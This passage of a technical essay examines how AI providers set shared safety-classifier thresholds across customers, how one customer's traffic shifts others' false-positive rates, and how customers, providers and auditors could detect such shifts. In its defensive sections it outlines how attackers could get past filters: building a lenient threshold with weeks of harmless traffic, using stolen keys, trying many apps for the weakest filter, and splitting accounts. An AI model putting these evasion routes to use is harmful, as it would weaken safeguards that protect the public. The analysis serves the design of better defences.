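Partial pooling reduces contamination mainly for large customers. Suppose one company's traffic doubles the typical record from 10 to 20 false alarms in 5,000 requests. The estimated false-alarm rate for the customer with 400 requests rises from 0.33% to 0.52%, although its own record hasn't changed. The estimate for the customer with a million requests stays at 1.99%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* applies a related method to groups of similar requests instead of customers. It adjusts the scores in each group with a simple formula, fitted using labels for about 1% of the data, and pulls each group's formula towards one fitted to all the data. Choosing the number of groups involves the same compromise, because too few groups mix unlike requests together and too many make each group's estimates unreliable. For a provider, grouping customers by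 industry might be more practical than giving every customer its own threshold.

### Guarantees for each group

Some methods mathematically guarantee a limit on how often a classifier flags harmless requests from each group. Conformal prediction, for example, does this by ranking scores. If the classifier has scored 99 harmless requests and the next harmless request comes from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. A threshold at the highest of the 99 scores therefore has a 1% chance of flagging the new request. Group-conditional conformal prediction repeats this calculation for each group, such as hospitals or security firms.

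With n examples, the lowest rate that this method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a group with five examples, for which the lowest possible limit is 16.7%. The guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples, so the actual rate for any one threshold can still exceed the limit. If a provider sets the threshold at the highest of 99 scores, there is a 37% chance that the actual false-positive rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident of a 1% limit, the provider again needs about 300 examples.

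The method assumes that old and new requests are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. A customer that launches a new product breaks this assumption. If the change affects 5% of the distribution of its requests, a rate limited to 1% could reach 6% in the worst case. A thousand requests from one long conversation also contain less information than a thousand from different people, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of requests.

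Multicalibration concerns the meaning of scores, not the false-positive rate. A score of 0.5 should mean a 50% chance of harm among hospital requests, among German requests and among German hospital requests. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, express this as a condition on every group and every range of scores. If f(x) is the score of request x, and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, then

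|E[h(x) g(f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

Here h(x) is 1 if the request belongs to the group, g(f(x)) is 1 if its score lies in the range, α is a tolerance, and E is the average over all requests. Under this condition, the differences between scores and outcomes nearly cancel within each group and range.

Meeting this condition for every customer would fix the pooled base-rate correction described earlier, which made scores too low for the abusive customer and too high for everyone else.

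MCGrad, a method developed at Meta, uses decision trees to find regions where the scores are wrong, based on features such as country and age, so the user doesn't have to supply a list of groups. Correcting one region can make the scores in another less accurate, so the method works in several rounds and stops when the results on held-out data no longer improve. Meta uses it on hundreds of its prediction models. In tests on live traffic, it beat Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one correction for everyone, on 24 of 27 models.

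These results show that group-wise correction can work at a very large scale, but Meta's models had plenty of labelled outcomes. A provider of AI models rarely learns whether a blocked request was truly harmful unless a person reviews it. MCGrad also assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the traffic it is applied to. Flagged requests and customers' complaints would not be a random sample.

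### Two experiments with different answers

No published experiment compares shared and separate thresholds for the customers of an AI model service. Two studies from 2026 compare them for other groups and reach different conclusions.

Rahman and colleagues studied agents that use tools, for example to pay an invoice. A payment instruction has several fields, and hidden text in an email may change one of them, such as the account number. The researchers gave each type of field, or role, its own threshold. For fields that name a recipient or an account, they wanted at most 2% to be both changed by an attacker and let through by the safeguard. This limit does not cover false alarms.

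They first showed why an overall limit can fail. If a group makes up a share p of all cases, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p within that group. About 12% of fields named a recipient or account, so an overall limit of 1% could allow an error rate of about 8% in those fields. In one test, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the safeguard let through every recipient or account field that an attacker had changed. By the same arithmetic, a customer that sends 2% of a service's harmless traffic could have a false-positive rate of 50% while the service as a whole stayed at 1%.

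The researchers then kept the thresholds fixed and replayed recorded runs of six models in two tests. One covered eight conditions with different models and attacks, and the other involved tools that had not been used to set the thresholds. The last column of the table shows how many harmless fields each method blocked or changed in the test with new tools.

| Frozen thresholds | New models and attacks: share within 2% limit | New tools: tests within 2% limit | New tools: harmless fields affected |
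|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 66% | 14 of 24 | 9.3% |
| One, conformal | 58% | 12 of 24 | 38.6% |
| One per role, fixed | 100% | 19 of 24 | 33.0% |
| One per role, conformal | 100% | 24 of 24 | 42.2% |

Separate thresholds clearly did better at staying within the limit. This may be partly because they were stricter, since they affected far more harmless fields than the single fixed threshold. But strictness can't explain the whole difference, because the single conformal threshold affected more harmless fields than the fixed thresholds for each role and still met the limit in fewer tests.

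Frozen thresholds became less reliable as conditions moved further from the original data, even when each role had its own threshold. The fixed ones failed in five of the 24 tests with new tools. In another experiment, they exceeded the 2% limit once the shift reached about 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Refitting thresholds to new data doesn't always help. It lowered the share of tests within the limit from 100% to 89% for the fixed thresholds and to 98% for the conformal ones, probably because the frozen thresholds had been stricter than the new conditions required.

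Rahman and colleagues also ran into the small-customer problem, with fields that contain passwords or other credentials. Each calibration sample had between 0 and 22 of these fields, but a 1% limit would need about 300. They pooled these fields with other high-risk ones. The resulting guarantee covers only the pool's average, so it gives little assurance about credentials alone. A provider that pooled its small customers would face the same limitation.

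In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from separate thresholds. They tested two language models that choose from a list of options, for instance to identify what a bank customer wants. Each model declines to answer if its estimated risk of error is above a threshold. The researchers wanted at most 10% of its answers to be wrong, and ran 27 tests with unfamiliar data on each model.

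With one threshold set on familiar data, the smaller model exceeded the 10% limit in 4 of the 27 tests and the larger one in 6. Using a separate threshold for unfamiliar inputs gave the same counts. Applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every input worked best, reducing the failures to 3 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, but the larger model then answered 52.7% of questions instead of 60.1%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this pattern only after their main analysis and say it needs confirmation.

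Separate thresholds had little effect here because the one for unfamiliar data was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. The system also had to guess which population each input came from. An AI provider could avoid errors from this guessing because it knows which account sent each request. *SHIFT-JEV* therefore suggests that separate thresholds are pointless when they are almost the same, but it is weaker evidence that they would fail for customers with very different traffic.

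*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found a similar pattern in safety routing, where software sends each request to whichever of several models it expects to answer most safely. In 82% to 91% of test cases, the router sent every request to the model that would have been chosen if one model had to handle them all. A more finely tuned system can therefore behave the same as a simple one.

Saeed and colleagues also show that a threshold can fail when it is based on too few examples. They gave each new type of data its own threshold, checked on 160 examples. On one set of financial news, the smaller model then answered only 1.2% of questions and got 40% of those wrong. In a separate test with a stricter limit of 5% and about 400 examples, five of six runs produced no usable threshold, and the model declined every familiar question. A safety filter that failed in this way might block all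 of a small customer's requests.

### Measures between shared and separate thresholds

Several simpler measures would limit one customer's influence without giving every customer its own threshold. The table uses the earlier example of an invented security firm that sends 20% of harmless traffic, with a rule that flags 1% of the harmless requests in the calibration sample. Harmful requests are assumed to look the same at every customer.

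| Rule | Other customers: false positives | Other customers: attacks caught | Security firm: false positives | Security firm: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled traffic | 0.013% | 26% | 4.9% | 26% |
| Firm's weight capped at 5% | 0.16% | 52% | 17% | 52% |
| Fixed sample with 2% security requests | 0.46% | 65% | 27% | 65% |
| Separate thresholds | 1% | 75% | 1% | 9% |
| Separate thresholds, none above 3 | 1% | 75% | 16% | 50% |

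#### Weight caps

A cap limits how much any customer counts in the calibration sample, whatever its share of traffic. With a cap of 5%, the threshold falls from 3.65 to 2.95 and the filter catches twice as many attacks, but the security firm gets more than three times as many false alarms. The provider's nominal target of a 1% false-positive rate also then holds only for the capped sample, and the rate in real traffic is about 3.5%.

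The cap works well against a large customer with bland traffic. If the invoice company, which sends half of all traffic, counted for only 5%, the other customers' false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.05% instead of doubling.

A customer could get around the cap by splitting its traffic between accounts, so the provider would have to apply the cap to the whole organisation. That is hard when the organisation hides its links to the accounts, as the companies behind the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts did.

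#### Fixed reference samples

With a fixed reference sample, the provider decides in advance how much of each kind of traffic to include. The threshold in the table would be the same whether the security firm sent 2% or 20% of all requests.

A provider could improve on a public dataset such as WildChat by collecting harmless requests from many industries and fixing each industry's share. The shares would still favour some customers over others, but the provider would choose them openly instead of letting the fastest-growing customer determine them.

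Reference samples can leave out important kinds of requests. To measure how much this matters, Bhatti and Vaddina used one set of requests to choose the safest model from a pool, then compared its rate of harmful answers on new requests with that of the model that turned out to be safest on them. The chosen model's rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher when the new requests were a random selection from the same data, and 4.5 to 11.3 points higher when they came from categories missing from the first set. The experiment tested how to choose models rather than thresholds, but it suggests that a provider should check a reference sample against industries it doesn't include.

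#### Rollout by customer group

A provider can also keep one threshold but change it for a few groups at a time. *CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) describes how researchers at Workday do this in a system that recommends reports to business customers. A model that needs little compute ranks the reports for every request, and a rule sends some requests to a procedure that needs more. The team measures results separately for different customer groups and changes the rule for a group only after that group passes a set check.

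They had good reason not to rely on an average, because the effect of ranking with a language model varied between users. In tests on public shopping data, it reduced quality by up to 30% for users with only one past purchase. In tests on film ratings, it helped users with long histories. An average across Workday's customers would also mainly describe the small fraction who send most of the requests.

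A provider might first give a new safety-filter threshold to a few customers in each industry and compare their false-positive rates. This would reveal a sharp rise for hospitals even if the average looked good. It would not prevent contamination if the provider had calculated the threshold from pooled traffic, but fewer customers would be affected before someone noticed. The delay is a serious disadvantage when the change fixes a dangerous jailbreak, because customers still waiting for the change would keep the weaker filter. A provider might reasonably use gradual rollout for routine changes and skip it in an emergency.

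#### Dedicated deployments

In a dedicated deployment, the provider runs a separate copy of the model or classifier for one customer. This removes any effect of sharing a batch with other customers and might let the customer postpone updates. But if the provider uses the same filter and threshold on every copy, a change based on other customers' traffic still reaches all of them.

The customer also has to pay for hardware that sits idle when its own traffic is low. It can often get a separate threshold without this expense. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), for example, describes a platform on which users share one guard model but choose their own categories and sensitivity settings.

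### A measured example from request routing

*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefits and drawbacks of separation in a different part of the service. The experiment tested LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that distributes requests among several copies of a model. When one copy returns a rate-limit error, LiteLLM stops using it for a few seconds. The gateway keeps one record of these pauses for all customers, so heavy use by one customer can send another's requests to a backup even after the original copy has recovered.

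The researchers changed LiteLLM to keep separate rate-limit records for each customer. In five pairs of runs, they waited until the main copies had recovered and then sent 60 requests from a customer that had not caused any of the errors. The original gateway wrongly sent 54 of them to the backup, while the modified one sent none.

With separate records, each customer had to find out for itself that the capacity was exhausted, so the median number of attempts on the overloaded copies rose from 15 to 209 when 64 customers sent requests at the same time. With 16 customers, the median response time under normal conditions rose from about 19 to 25 milliseconds. Memory use also grew with the number of customers, although 1,024 of them needed only 368 kilobytes.

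Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a shorter waiting time for everyone. This helped the innocent customer as much as separate records did, but it also let the customer that had caused the overload return early, while separate records kept that customer waiting. Similarly, relaxing a shared safety threshold after one customer complains also helps customers who should still face restrictions.

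The modified gateway still kept a shared record of genuine faults in a copy of the model, since these affect every customer. Providers could divide safety information in a similar way. A newly discovered jailbreak works through any account, so providers should share its detection across customers. Frequent false alarms on one company's chemistry questions are specific to that company and need not affect anyone else.

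The comparison is limited because the experiment measured availability and did not involve safety filters. Separating thresholds would also be harder than separating these records, because a rate-limit error is a clear event that the gateway can record after one request, while a provider needs hundreds of examples to estimate a false-positive rate.

### Can bad actors earn a lenient threshold?

Setting each customer's threshold from its own traffic makes the filter most lenient for customers whose harmless requests look most dangerous. In the table above, raising the security firm's threshold to 4.33 cuts its false-positive rate to 1%, but the filter then catches only 9% of attacks sent through the firm's account. A criminal who stole one of the firm's keys could get most attacks past the filter.

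Criminals could also earn such a threshold themselves. They could open an account, send harmless questions about security for a few weeks and begin the attack once the threshold had risen. Partial pooling would slow them down. The fraudulent Claude accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If the provider's general experience counted as 5,000 requests, those 670 exchanges would make up only 12% of an account's estimate. But a patient attacker could raise this share to half by sending 5,000 harmless requests.

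A maximum threshold is a more dependable defence. If no customer's threshold can exceed 3, the filter catches half of the attacks made through the security firm, and the firm's false-positive rate is 16%. That rate is still high for daily work, but it is lower than the 37% the firm would have at the other customers' threshold. The provider could set a lower maximum for biological weapons than for offensive language.

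A provider might also use traffic data only to make thresholds stricter, and relax them only for customers it has vetted. This would suit businesses with simple needs. An invoice company's harmless requests score so low that its threshold could drop to about 1.1 and the filter would still flag only 0.1% of them. The filter would then catch 97% of attacks sent through the company's account, compared with 75% at the ordinary threshold. The company would hardly notice the change, but false alarms could rise suddenly if it began a new kind of work.

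### Should the same request get different answers?

With separate thresholds, one person might get an answer to a question about getting past a login page, while another who asks the same question in a different company's app gets a refusal. The second person may have no idea why. This seems unfair, especially if both have the same innocent purpose.

A shared threshold is also unequal because it gives some customers far more false alarms than others, even though it treats identical requests alike. When customers' harmless requests have different scores, a single threshold generally produces different false-positive rates.

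The account a request comes from can also be relevant evidence. In the example of the abuse campaign, about 9% of the abusive customer's requests were harmful, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Suppose the provider knows this and blocks any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. With the same invented score distributions as before, the false-positive rate is about 1.2% for the abusive customer's harmless end users and 0.007% for other customers' harmless end users. Each block is based on an accurate estimate, but an innocent person is about 160 times as likely to be blocked because of other people who use the same app. Safety identifiers could reduce this unfairness by letting the provider judge end users separately, if each has enough history.

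Setting different thresholds for different customers also lets attackers look for the most lenient one. If anyone can sign up for ten apps built on the same model, an attacker can try them all and keep using the most lenient, so stricter filters on the other nine offer little protection against that person. Lenient thresholds are therefore safer in a hospital's internal tool, which only its staff can use, than in a public app with the same traffic.

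## How could a customer or provider detect the effect?

A customer can't see the provider's threshold or other customers' traffic, so it can only keep sending the same requests and watch for changes in how the service treats them. A provider has the scores of every customer's requests, so it can test directly whether one customer moved the threshold for the others.

### A fixed set of test prompts

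The customer collects prompts that resemble its real requests and checks by hand that they are harmless. For the code-review company, most would be routine, and some would be borderline, like the question about getting past a login page. The company then sends the whole set regularly, say every Monday, with the same model and settings, and records what happens to each prompt.

A customer should count blocks, fallbacks and the model's own refusals separately. If the provider replaced half its blocks with fallbacks, a combined failure rate would stay the same even though end users got quite different service. The customer should also count delays separately, although OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules.

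Some services label these outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a response carries the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier declines a request, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. If another model answers instead, the response names that model. OpenAI returns the error code "cyber_policy" when it restricts access over suspected cyber misuse. A refusal that the model learned in training arrives as ordinary text, so a person or a program has to read the text to detect it.

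*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests a simple measure of change between two versions of a system:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives request x, so D is the share of test requests whose outcome type changes between versions. If 15 of 2,000 prompts are newly blocked and 10 previously blocked ones now get through, there are 25 changed prompts to inspect and D is 1.25%, although the block rate rises by only 0.25 percentage points.

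### How many prompts does it take?

To compare a block rate p₁ in one period with p₂ in another, the customer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts in each period. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change (80% power). For a rise in false blocks from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 prompts per period.

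Other customers saw this rise in the earlier example, when a bland customer grew to half of all traffic. If the bland customer had only a tenth of the traffic, the rate would go from 1% to 1.11%. Detecting that change would take about 133,000 prompts per period, and few customers would run a test that large.

Borderline prompts are much more sensitive to the effect than routine ones. If their scores resemble those of the invented security firm, their block rate rises from 37% to 48% when the bland customer grows to half of traffic. Testing about 330 borderline prompts per period would be enough to detect that rise. But the results would reveal little about how routine requests are treated, so the test set needs both kinds.

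The formula treats the two periods as separate samples. A customer that reuses its prompts can compare each one with itself, which takes fewer prompts. If only the threshold moved, prompts would change in one direction, and six newly blocked prompts with none newly allowed would be enough for significance. About 800 prompts would give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. In practice, some prompts flip at random in both directions, so the customer would need more.

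Rewording a few questions many times doesn't produce a large sample, because answers to different versions of the same question tend to agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore uses six versions of each question but counts each question as one independent unit.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At 5% significance, weekly comparisons would give two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Using a 0.1% level would reduce this to about one every twenty years, but the customer would then need about 5,000 prompts a week.

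### Why a detected change doesn't show its cause

A customer who sees false blocks double may not be able to tell why. Another customer's traffic may have moved the threshold, or the provider may have updated the model or retuned a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Batching and random sampling can also change answers.

An outsider may learn little from even a large change in a model's behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 with published results from August. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Kaplan notes that OpenAI can point the API name used in these tests at a new version without changing the name, so a model update is one possible cause. Differences in how the two sets of tests were run are another.

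Random variation can be large. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels across the runs. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its top-ranked token, 5% to 12% of the prompts got different labels, partly because the model that judged the answers was inconsistent. Harmless prompts may be more stable, but a customer that sends each borderline prompt once could easily mistake chance for a new policy. The batch effects that Kadadekar measured were much smaller than this random variation.

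### Controls that narrow down the cause

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Random sampling | More requests to pay for |
| Capability prompts | A general change in the model or hardware | An update may affect only refusals |
| Second account | A penalty for the first account's conduct | The provider may treat accounts differently for other reasons |
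| Pinned model version | An ordinary model update | Filters can still change |
| Reason codes | Mistaking a block for a trained refusal | No explanation of why the filter changed |

The customer can run the whole set twice on the same day and compare the results, which Kaplan calls a null test. If the two runs disagree on 2% of prompts, a 2% disagreement between runs on different Mondays is no evidence of a change. For one model Larsen tested, a single run matched the usual outcome 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at the highest temperature. Using three runs at that temperature raised the match rate to about 95%.

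Capability prompts test skills unrelated to safety, such as arithmetic. If the answers to these prompts change along with the refusals, the cause is probably a new model or different serving hardware. If the answers stay the same while blocks rise, a change in the safeguards is more likely.

A second account is useful because OpenAI's extra checks depend on an account's recent activity as well as the request. If both accounts get more blocks for the same prompts, the first account's record is probably not the cause. Borderline test prompts may themselves count as suspicious and add to an account's record. Sending them under their own safety identifier would help keep any penalty away from real end users. The customer should also tell the provider about the second account, or it might look like an attempt to evade a restriction.

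Fallbacks can also distort repeated runs. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the other model. An identical test prompt sent during that time might therefore not give an independent result. Testers can avoid this by waiting longer, or by turning fallbacks off and counting blocks.

Some providers let customers pin a model version, which keeps them on a fixed release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only five of the nine providers it examined documented a version that customers could pin. Even with a pinned version, a provider can change a classifier without changing the version number. Release notes may not help, because only two of the nine providers explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in theirs.

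*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers run tests like these before adopting an update, and hold the update back if it fails. This works for a new model version that the customer can postpone, but not for a change to the provider's own filters.

With all these controls, a customer might show that a shared filter changed while the model and the customer's own account record did not. The customer still couldn't tell whether another customer's traffic caused the change.

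### Published tests for silent changes

Researchers have developed much cheaper ways to detect changes in the model itself. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a reference model. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a standard statistical test to text that developers can collect routinely. It also suggests that developers share this data through community-run observatories, which would spread the cost.

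Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. These fluctuate slightly, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect a model that has had just one extra step of training, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

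*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At the lowest temperature, the answer alternates between the two, but a tiny change in the model breaks the tie and one of them stops appearing. The test sends each of five such prompts three times.

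The table compares the methods' power and cost. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The annual costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. The figures for tied prompts come from a different set of models, so small differences in AUC mean little.

| Method | Detection power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
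| First-token probabilities | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| 100 algebra questions | AUC 0.878 | $332 a year |
| *Model Equality Testing* | AUC 0.670 | $146 a year |
| Tied prompts | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year |
| Fingerprint of simple choices | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The fingerprint in the last row comes from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They ask a model to pick from lists of numbers, letters or colours, 250 times in all, and compare its preferences with a stored record from a trusted source. The test looks for resellers that substitute a cheaper model, which is a bigger change than one step of training and easier to detect. A changed setting can also trigger the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) similarly criticises any audit that relies on a single reference, because providers legitimately choose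 different settings for the same model.

On live services, the first-token method found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The tied-prompt method found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

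None of these experiments measured changes in safety filters. The letter "x" and a choice of colours are far from any safety threshold, so a provider could move its threshold a long way without affecting the results. This makes the methods a useful control, because if the tied prompts show no change but false blocks have doubled, the filter is a more likely cause than the model.

The larger test set is also affordable. At the prices Miao and colleagues list for GPT-6 Sol, a round of 2,300 prompts of 100 tokens each, with answers cut off after 50 tokens, would cost about $1.60. Cutting answers short would miss blocks that come later, so some answers should run to the end.

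### The provider's direct test

A provider can recalculate the threshold from the same calibration sample with one customer's requests left out. It then applies the old and new thresholds to every other customer's requests and compares their false-positive and detection rates. If τ is the threshold with everyone included and τ₋ⱼ the threshold without customer j, the effect of j on customer i's false-positive rate is

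FPRᵢ(τ) − FPRᵢ(τ₋ⱼ)

In the earlier example, the invented bland customer and security firm each joined the same existing customers. The test would show that adding the bland customer, with half of all traffic, raises the others' false positive rate by one percentage point but improves detection by eight points. Adding the security firm, with 20% of traffic, removes nearly all their false positives but lowers detection by 49 points. If a provider reported only false positives, the security firm would appear only to benefit the other customers.

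The test also detects effects that cancel each other out. Suppose the bland customer sends 36% of harmless traffic and the security firm sends 1%. The threshold is then 2.33, the same as if neither had joined, so comparing the service before and after they joined would show no change. Leaving out the bland customer raises the threshold to 2.54 and cuts the other customers' false positive rate to 0.55%, while leaving out the firm lowers the threshold to 2.15 and raises the rate to 1.6%.

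Removing any requests changes a threshold slightly, so the provider should also remove random samples of the same size for comparison. With 10,000 harmless requests, removing a random tenth would typically shift the false-positive rate by about 0.03 percentage points. Removing a bland customer with a tenth of the traffic would shift it by 0.11 points, well above the typical random shift. An outside customer would need 133,000 prompts per period to notice the same effect.

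The calculation takes little compute because the scores already exist. If the provider trained the classifier on customers' requests, measuring the full effect takes far more, because the provider would have to retrain the classifier without customer j. The provider should also leave out linked accounts as a group, because removing just one of the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts would change almost nothing, even if together they had shifted a baseline.

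No provider appears to have published results from such a test.

### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor could repeat the test without reading anyone's conversations if the provider's logs contained the following:

- a coded customer name for each request, with linked accounts grouped together;
- the classifier's score and version, the threshold in force and the outcome, for requests that passed as well as those it flagged;
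- the model version and any special access the customer had;
- a record of which requests the provider used for calibration, how it weighted them and how it decided which were harmless;
- the date of each change to a classifier or threshold, and the reason for it.

An auditor needs data on the requests that passed, because the false-positive rate can't be calculated from flagged requests alone. The reviewers' labels are harder to check. If reviewers had marked authorised penetration tests as attacks, the mistake wouldn't show in the scores, and the auditor would need to read the text of at least a sample of requests. For customers with zero data retention, that text no longer exists unless the customer kept it.

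The records customers can already retrieve contain much less. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* describes an alert about potentially unintended actions, such as a data transfer. The alert includes the time, the model, the request's code and the type of problem, but no score, threshold or classifier version. For requests under zero data retention, the field for the reason is empty.

Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to match a response to the safety evaluation of the exact system that produced it. They propose that providers log changes to components such as classifiers and routing rules, and disclose them within a fixed period. They also want legal protection for good-faith testing, because six of the nine had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

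Replicate, a hosting company, already partly solves this problem for models by identifying each deployed version with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. A provider could attach a similar code for its classifier and threshold to every response. Customers would then know when a shared filter changed, without the code revealing to attackers the score at which it blocks.
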